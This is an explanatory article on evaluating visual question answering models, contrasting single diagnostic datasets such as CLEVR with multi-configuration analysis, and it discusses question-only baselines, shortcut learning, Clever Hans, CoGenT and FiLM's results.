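# Single Diagnostic Datasets and Multi-Configuration Analysis: How to Establish What a Neural Network Has Learned

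## What is a diagnostic dataset, and what is it meant to prove?

A diagnostic dataset is a fixed set of test items built to reveal particular abilities in a model rather than to imitate real use. The best-known example in visual reasoning is *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016), which contains 100,000 computer-generated pictures of simple solid shapes and about a million automatically generated questions, such as "How many objects are either small cylinders or metal things?" A neural network that answers such questions correctly would seem to have learned to count and to combine properties, but researchers dispute whether one dataset can establish that. In *How clever is the FiLM model, and how clever can it be?*, Kuhnle, Xie and Copestake (2018) instead recommended multi-configuration analysis, which means studying one model under many test or training conditions and drawing conclusions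 from the pattern of results.

### The task and its scoring

Both approaches developed in research on visual question answering, the task of answering a written question about an image. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) named the task and introduced a dataset of the same name, which became the standard benchmark. The dataset contains 204,721 photographs. Crowd workers, told to stump a "smart robot", wrote three questions about each photograph, and ten other workers answered each question. A model's answer earns min(*n*/3, 1) points, where *n* is the number of workers who gave exactly that answer, so an answer given by at least three workers earns full marks. Almost nine in ten answers are a single word, so most early models chose from a list of the most frequent answers.

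Researchers normally divide such a collection into training data, from which the model learns, and test data, which they keep back to measure its accuracy, usually as the share of correct answers. Both parts come from the same distribution, meaning the same sources and the same mixture of questions and answers. *Evaluating visually grounded language capabilities using microworlds* (Kuhnle, 2020) explains that a model that had only memorised its training items would fail on new ones, and that the common distribution ensures the training data could in principle have taught whatever the test requires. But researchers who follow this practice also assume that one dataset can represent the whole task, and they count anything beyond exact memorisation as generalisation, including relying on patterns in the collection that have nothing to do with the task.

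An accuracy score means little without a baseline. The simplest baseline is the chance level, the score expected from random guessing. This is 50% on true-or-false statements if both answers are equally common, and 12.5% on questions with eight equally common answers. On VQA, the chance level is too low a baseline, because a program that answers "yes" to everything scores 29.66% overall and 70.81% on the yes/no questions. Only about 59% of the workers' yes/no answers were "yes". The scoring rule helps to explain the gap, because "yes" earns full marks if at least three workers gave that answer, even if most said "no".

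### Answering from the wording alone

A more demanding baseline is the question-only model, which receives the question but never the image. Researchers train and score it like any other model, and its accuracy shows how well answers can be predicted from the question alone. *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization* (2018) notes that new datasets have often come with some form of this "blind" model for this purpose.

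On VQA, the best question-only model that Agrawal and colleagues trained scored 50.39%, and adding the image to the same design raised that to only 57.75%. On yes/no questions, the image raised the score from 78.41% to 80.50%. In one comparison on questions beginning "How many", adding the image lowered the score from 43.78% to 40.33%, while people who could see the photograph scored 86.32%. Without the question-only score, a reader might have taken the 40.33% as evidence of some rudimentary counting.

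Common sense accounts for part of this, since a question like "What color is the banana?" can usually be answered without the photograph. But people who answered without the photograph scored only 40.81%, about ten points below the question-only network. *Ask Your Neurons* (2015) reports the same pattern on DAQUAR, an earlier and smaller photograph dataset, where a language-only model scored 17.15%, the best model with vision scored 19.43%, and people without the image scored 7.86%. The networks had evidently learned regularities specific to each dataset as well as facts about the world.

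*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) documents some of these regularities. In VQA, "tennis" is the right answer to 41% of questions that start with "What sport is", and answering "yes" without looking at the image is right for 87% of questions that start with "Do you see a". These patterns arose because workers looked at a photograph while they wrote the questions, and people seldom ask whether they can see a clock tower unless there is one. Similarly, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, found that workers asked "What covers the ground?" only when the answer was snow. They also tested models on 263 questions that each appear with at least 25 different images. For 56% of these questions, a standard network gave the same answer for at least half the images. They noted that this is in a sense correct behaviour,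 since training rewards a network for capturing the statistics of its dataset.

To remove the problem, the answer must become less predictable given the question, P(A|Q). Making all answers equally common overall would balance P(A), but a model could still exploit the link between a particular phrase and its usual answer. Goyal and colleagues therefore asked workers to find, for each question and photograph, a similar photograph with a different answer, so that a model without the image must get at least one of the pair wrong. When they tested models trained on the original data on these balanced items, the question-only score fell from 48.21% to 41.40%, and the score of the 2016 VQA challenge winner fell from 60.36% to 54.22%. The models with vision lost nearly as much as the model without it, which suggests that a good part of their success had also come from the wording. The balancing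 was incomplete because workers found no suitable second photograph among the 24 offered for 22% of the questions, often because the alternative answers are rare in the world, as with bananas that are not yellow.

*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) introduces new splits of VQA in which the most common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. A model that has learned to say "white" whenever a question starts with "What color is the" therefore scores worse on the test set.

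### Clever Hans

Johnson and colleagues compared such models to Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s, and gave their dataset a name that sounds like "clever" in his honour. Hans belonged to a Mr. von Osten and answered questions by tapping a hoof. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men reported that they had found no deliberate tricks. Many people took this to mean that the horse could think, though the commission had not set out to answer that question.

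The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions, as he recounts in *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911). He and his colleagues showed the horse cards with numerals on them. Hans gave the right answer 98% of the time when the questioner knew the number, but 8% of the time when nobody present could see the card. In another test, two people each whispered a number into the horse's ear, so that only Hans could know the sum. He got 3 of 31 sums right, but 29 of 31 when the experimenters repeated the sums knowing the answers. Tests with large blinders showed that Hans depended on seeing the questioner. He was right in 89% of trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he could not. The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without knowing it when the taps reached the right number.

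Von Osten had first supplied smaller blinders for the tests, and with these Pfungst often could not tell whether the horse had peered round the edge. Hans was right in 24% of the trials in which he certainly saw nothing and in 72% of the doubtful ones. If Pfungst had counted the doubtful trials as blind, the horse would have scored about 53% "without seeing", and the experiment would have seemed to support the wrong conclusion. Harder sums would not have exposed the horse either, as long as the questioner knew the answers.

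Johnson and colleagues use the horse Clever Hans to show why a test needs to be free of stray cues. Kuhnle's point is that it took a series of controlled experiments, each testing another explanation, to find out what Hans was doing.

### One statement, many configurations

Suppose a model is given a picture and the statement "a square is to the left of a circle", and must say whether the statement is true of the picture. Kuhnle, Xie and Copestake used this form of task. Chance accuracy is 50% when true and false items are equally common.

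The statement belongs to an instance type, a class of test items that require the same ability, in this case comparing positions. "There are two squares" belongs to another type, which requires counting. A test configuration specifies the instance type and everything else about the test items, including how many objects a picture contains, whether they may overlap, where they may lie, and whether the wording is "a square is to the left of a circle" or "a circle is to the right of a square". A training configuration specifies everything about how the model is produced, including the mixture and order of statements in the training data, the architecture (the network's design), the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and the random seed that determines the network's starting values. A generator is a program that produces test items from adjustable settings, so a new test configuration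 requires changing a setting rather than collecting new photographs.

Suppose that every picture contains exactly one square and one circle, each placed at random across the full width. The intended rule, the one the designers want the model to learn, is to compare the two positions. A model might instead check only whether the square lies in the left half of the picture. That is a shortcut, a rule that works on the usual test data and fails elsewhere, and a little integration gives its accuracy:

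∫₀^½ (1 − *x*) d*x* + ∫_½^1 *x* d*x* = 3/8 + 3/8 = 75%,

where *x* is the square's horizontal position. The first term covers squares in the left half with the circle further right, the second covers squares in the right half with the circle further left. A question-only baseline would stay at 50% and raise no alarm, because this shortcut uses the image. If the generator now places both shapes in the left half, the shortcut answers "true" every time and its accuracy drops to 50%, while the intended rule still gets everything right. The test statement has not changed at all.

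### Three claims

Suppose next that a model reaches 98% on a set of such items. Three claims are then easily confused:

- The model scores well on this dataset.
- The model has the ability, here that of judging "left of" by comparing positions.
- The architecture can acquire the ability from suitable data.

Measurement alone can establish a model's score on a diagnostic dataset, within sampling error. A claim that the model has the tested ability also covers pictures and wordings outside the dataset, and supporting it requires test configurations in which the likely shortcuts and the intended rule give different answers. Kuhnle places the burden of proof on the experimenter, who should initially assume that a model lacks the ability and treat a small gain in accuracy as weak evidence against that assumption.

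A claim about an architecture also covers networks that may not have been trained yet. One successful training run is enough to show that the architecture can learn an ability under that training configuration. A failed run proves much less, since another mixture of data or another seed might have succeeded. Kuhnle and colleagues ask about both the model and the architecture in their title. They studied FiLM, a visual question answering network in which the question rescales and shifts the image features layer by layer. FiLM failed to learn most kinds of relational statement when trained on these alone, but could learn some of them after training on simpler ones. It would therefore have been wrong to conclude from the networks that failed that the architecture cannot learn to judge relations.

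### The dispute

When a model gives a wrong answer about a photograph, it may have failed to recognise an object, reasoned badly or lacked common knowledge, and the score does not distinguish between these causes. Johnson and colleagues designed the diagnostic dataset CLEVR to address this problem. Its simple scenes contain all the information needed to answer the questions, which are sampled so that their wording does not give the answers away. Each question also comes with a record of the reasoning steps it requires, so researchers can compare models on specific skills such as counting or comparing attributes. Johnson and colleagues did not regard the total score as the goal. They warned that a hand-written program with built-in knowledge of CLEVR's shapes might do well on it and be useless elsewhere, and they advised using CLEVR alongside other datasets.

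Kuhnle, Xie and Copestake accept much of this and count the labelling of questions by instance type among CLEVR's advantages. They object to treating any dataset, "even an explicitly diagnostic one", as if it were the task. They would abandon the idea of "datasets as tasks" and move effort from building models to analysing them. Kuhnle later generalised the argument. Nobody can write down the rules for recognising speech, so a large sample of speech is the best available description of the problem. Counting, however, has explicit rules, and a researcher who wants to know whether a system can count would naturally vary the number and kind of objects and then follow up on the errors. Kuhnle calls one complete setting of a generator a "unit test", after the small checks that programmers run on single functions, and wants such tests to end in a clear pass or fail.

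The two positions are closer in practice than the slogan suggests. Johnson and colleagues promised to release the code for generating new images and questions, and Kuhnle would keep fixed benchmarks for comparing systems, because a fair comparison requires testing every system on the same items. Under his alternative, laboratories that choose their own configurations cannot compare scores directly, and a researcher who can keep trying settings will probably find one that a model fails.

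Fixed datasets and generators differ in when the variation is chosen. The designers of a fixed dataset choose it before they know how a future model will behave, and others can use their annotations to break down the results only by the properties the designers foresaw. With a generator, a researcher can follow up a suspicious result by testing a new configuration, as Pfungst did when he used larger blinders after doubtful trials. The difference is even greater for claims about architectures, because annotations can be used to break down test scores but don't change the training mixture. A model trained on all of CLEVR has been trained on counting, comparison and spatial questions together, so researchers can't determine from any breakdown of its test results whether it would have learned "left of" without the other kinds of question.

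## How does CLEVR control for bias, and what did it reveal?

The best argument for a single diagnostic dataset is that its designers control it. A program generated every scene and question in CLEVR, so Johnson and colleagues knew exactly what each image contained and which steps led to each answer. They used this knowledge to remove questions that a model could answer by guessing, and later to sort the models' errors by the kind of reasoning involved.

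### Building a scene

Each image starts as a scene graph, which lists the objects with their attributes and positions and records which are left of, right of, in front of or behind which others. The generator picks three to ten objects at random. Each is a cube, sphere or cylinder, small or large, in shiny metal or matte rubber and one of eight colours, which makes 96 possible combinations. Objects may not intersect, each must be at least partly visible, and the generator leaves a small margin between their centres so that there is little doubt about which is further left. The graphics program Blender then renders the picture, with small random shifts of the lights and camera.

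In ordinary speech, the meaning of "behind" depends on the viewpoint and the context. Johnson and colleagues found it hard to generate questions that respected this, so they used a geometric definition, in which one object is behind another if it lies further along the camera's viewing direction, projected onto the ground. This makes every answer unambiguous, but CLEVR's spatial words don't quite match ordinary usage. Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, asked crowd workers to write their own questions about CLEVR images, and noticed that the workers used "left" and "right" differently.

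### From program to question

Every question has a functional program, the sequence of elementary steps that produces its answer from the scene graph. Take an example that Johnson and colleagues work through, a scene with three objects. From front to back, they are a small brown cube, a grey cylinder and a large brown cube. The program for "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" has seven steps:

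1. Take all the objects in the scene.
2. Keep the cylinders, which leaves the grey one.
3. Check that exactly one object is left.
4. Find everything behind it, which is the large cube.
5. Keep the cubes, which leaves the large cube.
6. Check again that exactly one object is left.
7. Report its colour, brown.

The last step determines the question's type, in this case a query about colour. Other types involve counting objects, checking whether something exists, comparing two numbers or comparing two objects' attributes.

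The programs come from 90 question families. Each family has one program with blanks and, on average, four ways of wording the question, such as "How many COLOUR MATERIAL things are there?" If the generator fills the first blank with "red" and leaves the second empty, it produces "How many red things are there?" and a program that keeps the red objects and counts them. Johnson and colleagues wrote one or two wordings for each family, collected more from crowd workers and added synonyms. Some families have as many as 19 blanks. Of the 999,968 questions, 853,554 are unique.

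Most ways of filling the blanks give bad questions. In the example scene, "What color is the cube?" is ill-posed because there are two cubes. If the small cube were missing, "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" would be degenerate, because the only cube could be found without looking for the cylinder. There are too many combinations to try all of them, so the generator fills one blank at a time and drops a partial question as soon as the scene rules it out, for instance if it mentions a sphere and the scene has none.

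Finally, the generator discards some valid questions so that the possible answers within each family are about equally common. Because questions in a family share their sentence structure, this weakens the link between phrasing and answer that made VQA's answers easy to guess.

### What the wording still gives away

To check the result, Johnson and colleagues trained a recurrent network that reads only the question and compared it with a simpler rule, which always gives the most common training answer for the question's type. On questions about a single attribute, both scored close to chance: 50% for size and material, 33.3% for shape and 12.5% for colour. Both also scored about 50% on questions about whether two objects share an attribute. On VQA's yes/no questions, by contrast, a question-only model had reached 78%.

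Some bias remained elsewhere. The question-only network scored about 60% on existence questions, where the simple rule scored 50%, and 42% on counting, where the rule scored 35%. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the length of the description causes the bias in existence questions. A scene is less likely to contain a "large red cube" than a "red cube", so a longer question more often has the answer "no". Balancing within families doesn't prevent this because questions in the same family can have different numbers of blanks filled. For counting, they could only bring the answers closer to an even distribution, since large counts are rare in scenes of at most ten objects.

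Question wording leaks the most about the answer in comparisons of numbers, such as "Are there fewer cubes than red things?" The 2017 follow-up by Johnson and colleagues reports that a model given only the question scores 63.0% on whether two numbers are equal, 73.2% on "less" questions and 71.7% on "more" questions. The set with the longer description probably tends to be smaller, so a model can guess well without the image. A model that sees the image and scores 70% on "less" questions has therefore shown no visual ability, although its score is 20 points above chance.

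### Where the early models failed

Johnson and colleagues tested four networks that received the image as well as the question. The best used stacked attention, which gives more weight to the parts of the image that seem relevant to the question. *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning* (Santoro, Raposo and colleagues, 2017) summarizes the results, listing an overall score of 68.5% for this network and 52.3% for the next best. People scored 92.6% on a sample of 5,500 questions, each answered by majority vote among three workers.

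The breakdown by question type was more informative than these totals. The attention network correctly answered 85.3% of questions about a single attribute, but like all the others it stayed near 50% on questions about whether two objects had the same colour, size, shape or material. So it could identify attributes but apparently not compare them. Johnson and colleagues thought that comparison required a short-term memory that these networks lacked, and suggested that the attention mechanism could not attend to two objects at once.

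Two later results count against that explanation. When the 2017 follow-up replaced the network's linear output with a small multilayer network, accuracy on attribute comparison rose to between 69.7% and 72.3%, depending on the attribute. Santoro and colleagues retrained a stacked-attention network end to end with better hyperparameters and got 75.4%. The original measurement was correct for the networks Johnson and colleagues trained, but their explanation was about what the architecture could do, and a different training configuration was enough to undermine it.

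The CLEVR paper also compared questions whose steps fit together differently. In a chain-structured question, each step depends on the one before, as in "the cube left of the sphere behind the cylinder". A tree-structured question has two branches that must both hold, as in "the cube that is left of the sphere and behind the cylinder", which also contains two spatial relations. On queries about attributes, the attention network scored 92% on chains and 74% on trees. On counting questions, it scored 55% on chains, against 49% for the question-only network, and no model beat the question-only network on counting questions with trees. The gap was similar between queries with one spatial relation (93%) and those that required finding an object with the same attribute as another (78%).

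### Effective questions

On queries about attributes, Johnson and colleagues found almost no relation between accuracy and the number of steps in a question's program, although one would expect longer questions to be harder. A reader might have concluded that the networks coped well with long chains of reasoning.

The example scene shows why this would be a mistake. To find a question's effective size, Johnson and colleagues remove steps from its program, starting with the innermost, and run the rest on the whole scene. The shortened program may handle several objects where the original required exactly one. Without the step that selects the cylinder, the program selects any cube that is behind another object. Only the large cube qualifies, so the answer is still brown. If the "behind" step is also removed, both cubes remain, and both are brown, so the answer doesn't change. Removing the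 step that selects cubes would leave all three objects, which are brown and grey. That would change the answer, so the pruning stops before that step. The effective question is "What color is the cube?", which has four steps instead of seven.

Someone who wants to know which cube the original question refers to needs the cylinder, so the question is not degenerate. But a network can get the right answer without finding the cylinder. Johnson and colleagues found that every model made more errors as effective size increased.

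### Absolute position

The same method exposed a shortcut like the one in the earlier square-and-circle example, where a model checks only which half of the picture the square is in. One CLEVR question asks for the material of the purple cube in front of a yellow metal sphere. If the front half of the image contains only one purple cube, a model can answer without finding the sphere.

Johnson and colleagues identified such questions by rerunning every program with a changed meaning for the spatial steps. A step that had selected the objects in front of the sphere, for example, now selected all objects in the front half of the image. If the answer stayed the same, absolute position was enough to answer the question. Among chain-structured questions where it was not enough, the attention network did significantly worse on attribute queries, no model beat the question-only network on counting,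 and none beat the most-common-answer rule on existence. They concluded that the models had not learned what the spatial relations mean.

This is good evidence about those networks because it comes from questions on which the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. This analysis would have been impossible on VQA, which has no programs to rerun. The selected questions may also be harder for other reasons, such as more crowded scenes, and breaking down results on a finished dataset can't fully separate these effects.

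### Swapping the colours

For the last of their original experiments, Johnson and colleagues generated two new versions of the dataset, together called CoGenT (the Compositional Generalization Test). In condition A, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. Condition B swaps the two sets of colours. Spheres can have any colour in both conditions. A model trained on condition A has therefore seen both shapes and all eight colours, but never combinations such as a blue cylinder or a red cube.

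The attention network, trained on A, named the colours of cubes and cylinders correctly 85% of the time in A and 51% of the time in B. Its accuracy on the colours of spheres hardly changed, so the new images alone did not cause the drop. The network had learned to associate shapes with colours. This association was strong but not absolute, since a network that chose only among the colours it had seen on each shape would have scored zero in B. Accuracy on material fell less, from 90% to 81%, presumably because both shapes had appeared in both materials during training.

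Johnson and colleagues point out in their follow-up that such a failure is unsurprising. If a model never sees a red cube, nothing in its training requires it to learn that "red" refers to colour and not to shape. CoGenT is also a small multi-configuration analysis, since it involves changing the training data and testing the same network under two conditions.

### FiLM

Within two years of CLEVR's release, several networks had scored above 95% on it. The one that matters most for the later dispute is FiLM (feature-wise linear modulation), which Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017) introduced.

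A convolutional network turns an image into feature maps, grids of numbers that each record how strongly some visual pattern is present at each place. FiLM works with 128 maps of 14 by 14 cells. A recurrent network reads the question and produces two numbers for each map, a scale γ and a shift β. A FiLM layer then computes

FiLM(*F*ᶜ) = γᶜ*F*ᶜ + βᶜ,

where *F*ᶜ is the feature map with index *c*. There are four such layers, one in each of four processing blocks, so the question controls the processing of the image through 4 × 128 × 2 = 1,024 numbers.

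Each pair of numbers applies to a whole map, so the question can make the network more or less sensitive to a pattern but can't directly point it to a place in the image. A later operation sets negative values to zero, so a scale near zero can switch a map off and a negative scale can reverse which places stay active. In one trained network, Perez and colleagues found a map that seemed to respond to grey and brown. Questions that mentioned particular colours changed its values, while questions without colours did not.

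Perez and colleagues add two maps that contain each cell's horizontal and vertical coordinates so that the network can use location. After the four blocks, the network takes the highest value of each map over the whole image, and a small classifier chooses one of CLEVR's 28 possible answers. The question affects the answer mostly through the scales. Replacing the scales in a trained network with their average values lowered accuracy by 65.4 points, while doing the same to the shifts lowered it by 1.0 point.

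FiLM reached 97.7% on CLEVR, about five points above human accuracy, after training only on images, questions and answers. Perez and colleagues took this as evidence that a general-purpose network can learn to reason about images without a built-in model of reasoning.

### The other near-perfect scores

Other designs build in more structure:

- The relation network of Santoro and colleagues applies one small network to every pair of image locations, together with the question, and adds up the results. It scored 95.5%.
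- In their follow-up, Johnson and colleagues trained one network to translate the question into a program and another to carry it out with a separate module for each function. This reached 96.9%.
- Hudson and Manning (2018), in *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning*, describe MAC, a chain of twelve identical cells that each focus on a few words, retrieve matching information from the image and update a memory. It scored 98.9%.
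- Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency by Design*, combined modules whose intermediate outputs people can inspect, and reached 99.1%.
- NS-VQA, by Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, turns the image into a table of objects and the question into a program, which ordinary Python code then runs on the table. It scored 99.8%.

Santoro and colleagues, Hudson and Manning and Yi and colleagues give accuracies by question type, in per cent:

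| System | Count | Exist | Compare numbers | Query attribute | Compare attribute | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer per type | 34.6 | 50.2 | 51.0 | 36.0 | 51.3 | 41.8 |
| Question only | 41.7 | 61.1 | 69.8 | 36.8 | 51.8 | 46.8 |
| Stacked attention, original | 52.2 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 85.3 | 52.3 | 68.5 |
| Stacked attention, retrained | 64.4 | 82.7 | 77.4 | 82.6 | 75.4 | 76.6 |
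| Relation network | 90.1 | 97.8 | 93.6 | 97.9 | 97.1 | 95.5 |
| Program generator | 92.7 | 97.1 | 98.7 | 98.1 | 98.9 | 96.9 |
| FiLM | 94.3 | 99.1 | 96.8 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 97.7 |
| MAC | 97.1 | 99.5 | 99.1 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 98.9 |
| NS-VQA | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| People | 86.7 | 96.6 | 86.5 | 95.0 | 96.0 | 92.6 |

Counting remained the weakest skill for almost every system, as it was for the original networks. These scores also depend on the amount of training data. When Hudson and Manning trained networks on a tenth of CLEVR's training questions, MAC reached 85.5%, but the others, including FiLM, scored between 49.0% and 54.9%, not far above the question-only baseline.

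The scores are evidence of different kinds of learning. Johnson and colleagues had attached programs to the questions so that researchers could diagnose models, but some of the best systems trained on them. The follow-up's model needed all 700,000 training programs to reach 96.9%, though 18,000 were enough for 95.4%. NS-VQA needed only 270. It learned to recognise objects and translate questions into programs, but its reasoning steps are code that Yi and colleagues wrote to cover the logic of CLEVR's questions. *Reasoning in Computer Vision* (2025), a survey, treats its 99.8% as evidence that explicit symbolic structure helps when images are clean and the set of possible programs is well defined. Yi and colleagues also retrained the system on scenes from the game Minecraft and reached 87.3%, which shows that the approach was not limited to CLEVR's shapes.

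CoGenT still separated these systems when CLEVR hardly could. Trained on condition A, FiLM scored 98.3% there and 75.6% in condition B across all question types. The program generator fell from 96.6% to 73.7%. NS-VQA scored highest in A, at 99.8%, but dropped to 63.9% in B, below a stacked-attention network's 68.7%.

Yi and colleagues could trace the fault because their system's parts are separate. The part that recognises objects had learned to identify shapes by their colour. When the researchers trained a new shape recogniser on grey-scale images, the score in condition B rose to 98.4% without any training on B.

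FiLM has no such separable part, but Perez and colleagues partly fixed the problem by adjusting its scales and shifts. For "How many cyan cubes are there?", they added the values for "cyan spheres" to those for "brown cubes" and subtracted those for "brown spheres". This method applied to a third of condition B's questions and raised accuracy on them from 71.5% to 80.7%. The trained network evidently contained some separate information about colour and shape that it did not use when processing the question normally.

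### Limits and extensions

Johnson and colleagues warned that built-in knowledge of CLEVR's world might be enough for a good score, and NS-VQA's hand-written reasoning shows how much such knowledge can help. Johnson and colleagues also advised combining CLEVR with other datasets. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025) give similar advice in *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, where they call CLEVR and CoGenT a "unit test" for compositional reasoning that belongs alongside tests on natural images. They use the term more loosely than Kuhnle does.

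The designers also expected others to change the dataset. They published the generator code, along with the scene graphs and programs for the training and validation questions, and noted that new question families would be easy to add. Yi and colleagues used the code to render 4,000 new images with object outlines marked, which the original dataset lacks. *NePTune* (2025) uses later tests built on CLEVR's environment, including visual puzzles in which a model must find objects that satisfy several conditions at once. Other researchers have rearranged the questions and scenes to test models that had already done well on the original.

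Researchers still report question-only baselines, too. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) reports them for three newer collections of generated scenes, two of them modelled on CLEVR. The scores range from 46.3% to 59.5% when training and test data contain the same combinations of attributes, so the wording of generated questions still reveals a good deal about the answers.

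## What does near-perfect accuracy on one dataset leave open?

FiLM's 97.7% on CLEVR is an average over many kinds of question, and a model can reach the same average in quite different ways. If a dataset contains several instance types, overall accuracy is

*A* = Σₜ *w*ₜ*a*ₜ,

where *w*ₜ is the share of items that belong to type *t* and *a*ₜ is the model's accuracy on them. Suppose a model gets 99.2% right on types that make up 97% of the dataset, and guesses between two answers on the other 3%. Its accuracy is 0.97 × 99.2% + 0.03 × 50% = 97.7%. Anyone who saw only the total would be unable to tell it from a model that scores 97.7% on every type.

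Reporting accuracy by question type solves this problem for the types that the designers labelled. FiLM's lowest score in CLEVR's five main categories was 94.3%, for counting, so it was not guessing on every question in any of them. But a model can still do badly on smaller groups of questions within a category, as the early networks did on CLEVR questions that could not be answered from absolute position.

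Breaking down a model's accuracy can't reveal failures on items that the dataset doesn't contain. CLEVR has no scenes with eleven objects, for instance, so a model could fail on all such scenes without lowering its CLEVR accuracy. The same is true of question forms that CLEVR's templates never produce, which other researchers later used to build a test called CLOSURE.

### Rules that agree on every item

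Even a score of 100% would not determine which rule a model has learned. In the earlier example of a square and a circle placed at random, a model that checked only whether the square was in the left half scored 75%, so a score of 98% would rule that shortcut out. But if the generator always put one shape in each half, the shortcut and the intended rule would give the same answer on every item, and both would score 100%. Testing on more items from this generator would not distinguish them. In general, if two rules give different answers on a share *d* of the items, their scores can differ by at most *d*.

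Training has the same limitation, because it rewards either rule equally. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrated this by training a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with this arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer predicted the answer. It could instead have used shape, as people would, or counted white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

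The data did not determine which of these rules the network learned, so the result also depended on the network's design. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have learned the location shortcut, because it detects the same patterns everywhere in an image. The loss function and the optimisation method also make some rules more likely than others, and separate training runs may differ by chance.

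Geirhos and colleagues arrange decision rules in nested groups. The largest contains every possible rule, most of which do not fit the training data. Some rules fit the training data but fail on new items from the same distribution. This is overfitting, and an ordinary test set exposes it. The rules that pass the ordinary test include both shortcuts and the intended rule. Geirhos and colleagues argue that only out-of-distribution tests, whose items differ systematically from the training data, can separate the two, and they want such tests to become standard. They think a good one should differ clearly from the training data, have a well-defined intended solution and be hard for most current models.

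### Counterexamples in an ordinary test set

Only out-of-distribution tests can separate the rules in the stars and moons dataset, because location predicted the answer perfectly. Many shortcuts in real datasets are less reliable, so the ordinary test set already contains some items on which they fail.

Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, looked for such items in VQA v2, the version of VQA that Goyal and colleagues had balanced with pairs of similar photographs. They focused mainly on shortcuts that combine the question with the image, which a question-only baseline cannot detect. For each training item, they listed the words in the question and the objects that a detector found in the photograph, then searched for combinations that often went with one answer. One rule they found was to answer "tennis" if the question contains "what" and "sport" and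 the photograph contains a racket. It matched 667 training items and was right on 98% of them. It fails on a photograph that contains a racket when the question is about the soccer field in the background.

The search produced about 1.12 million rules, roughly 90% of which used both words and objects. A classifier that only applied these rules scored 42.3% on the validation set, close to the 44.1% of a question-only network. Dancette and colleagues then collected as counterexamples the 63,298 validation items, about 30% of the total, on which every matching rule was wrong. UpDown, a widely used attention model, scored 63.5% overall, 76.7% on items where at least one rule was right, and 33.9% on the counterexamples. Another model, BLOCK, scored 0.4 points higher than UpDown overall but 1.0 point lower on the counterexamples, so its overall lead came entirely from items where at least one rule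 was right.

The counterexamples tend to have less common answers and may be harder for other reasons, so the drop alone does not prove that the models used these shortcuts. The models' answers to particular questions are stronger evidence. One rule gives "skateboarding" when the question contains "what", "this" and "sport" and the photograph shows a skateboard. It matched 31 validation items and was wrong on four of them. UpDown and a pretrained model, ViLBERT, answered "skateboarding" on all 31, including the four where the rule was wrong, while the question-only network never did.

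Dancette and colleagues also tested seven methods for reducing bias, all developed on the version of VQA whose most common answers differ between training and test. Four of the methods raised UpDown's accuracy by more than 12 points on that version, but none raised it by more than half a point on the counterexamples.

### Why one out-of-distribution test is not enough

A method or model can thus do well on one kind of unfamiliar data and not on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on one dataset for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and tested them on seven other datasets. At least one model did well on each test set, but every model did badly on at least one. OPT 30B, for example, scored 86.0% on one test set and 49.7% on another, where chance was 50%.

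Boglioni and colleagues also tested each model repeatedly during fine-tuning to see whether its scores on different test sets rose together, after allowing for its accuracy on ordinary test data. The scores did rise together for some models and pairs of test sets, but for others, one score tended to rise as the other fell. The study covered a single task, but its result fits the argument that passing an out-of-distribution test excludes only the shortcuts that fail on it.

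Which shortcuts fail depends on how the test data differ from the training data. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) distinguishes diversity shift, where test inputs come from a region that the training data did not cover, from correlation shift, where a misleading association in the training data changes or reverses. If the stars and moons were drawn in new sizes, a network that counted white pixels would fail, but one that relied on location would pass. The location-based network would fail if stars appeared where the moons used to be. CoGenT's colour swap involves both kinds of shift, since it creates new combinations and reverses an association.

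The reason a model fails may also be hard to identify. A main example in Geirhos and colleagues is that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, recognise objects by texture and largely ignore shape. Part of the evidence came from images that combined one object's shape with another's texture. Networks classified a cat with an elephant's skin, for example, as an elephant.

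Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the added textures also carried pieces of outline and filled the background as well as the object. They instead suppressed one cue at a time and measured how much of the original accuracy remained. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, kept 80% of its accuracy without texture, but only 28% when they cut the image into small patches and shuffled them, which destroys local shape. People kept 76%. This network was much more fragile than people, but texture was not the main reason. With a more modern training method, the same architecture kept 62% on the shuffled images.

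### Leaks in generated data

Even when designers control how a dataset is generated, it can contain regularities that they did not intend. In CLEVR, a mild case, a model can often guess the answers to number comparisons from the wording. RAVEN, a dataset of computer-generated matrix puzzles, had a more serious flaw. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of figures with the last one missing, and the model must choose the missing figure from eight options. The original generator made each wrong option by changing one attribute of the right answer. If the right answer is a large black triangle, the wrong options might include a small black triangle, a large grey triangle and a large black square. "Large", "black" and "triangle" are then the most common values among the options, so a network can find the answer without seeing the grid. Networks given only the options scored highly. Two corrected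 versions, I-RAVEN and RAVEN-FAIR, generate the wrong options differently, so that the right answer no longer has the most in common with the other options.

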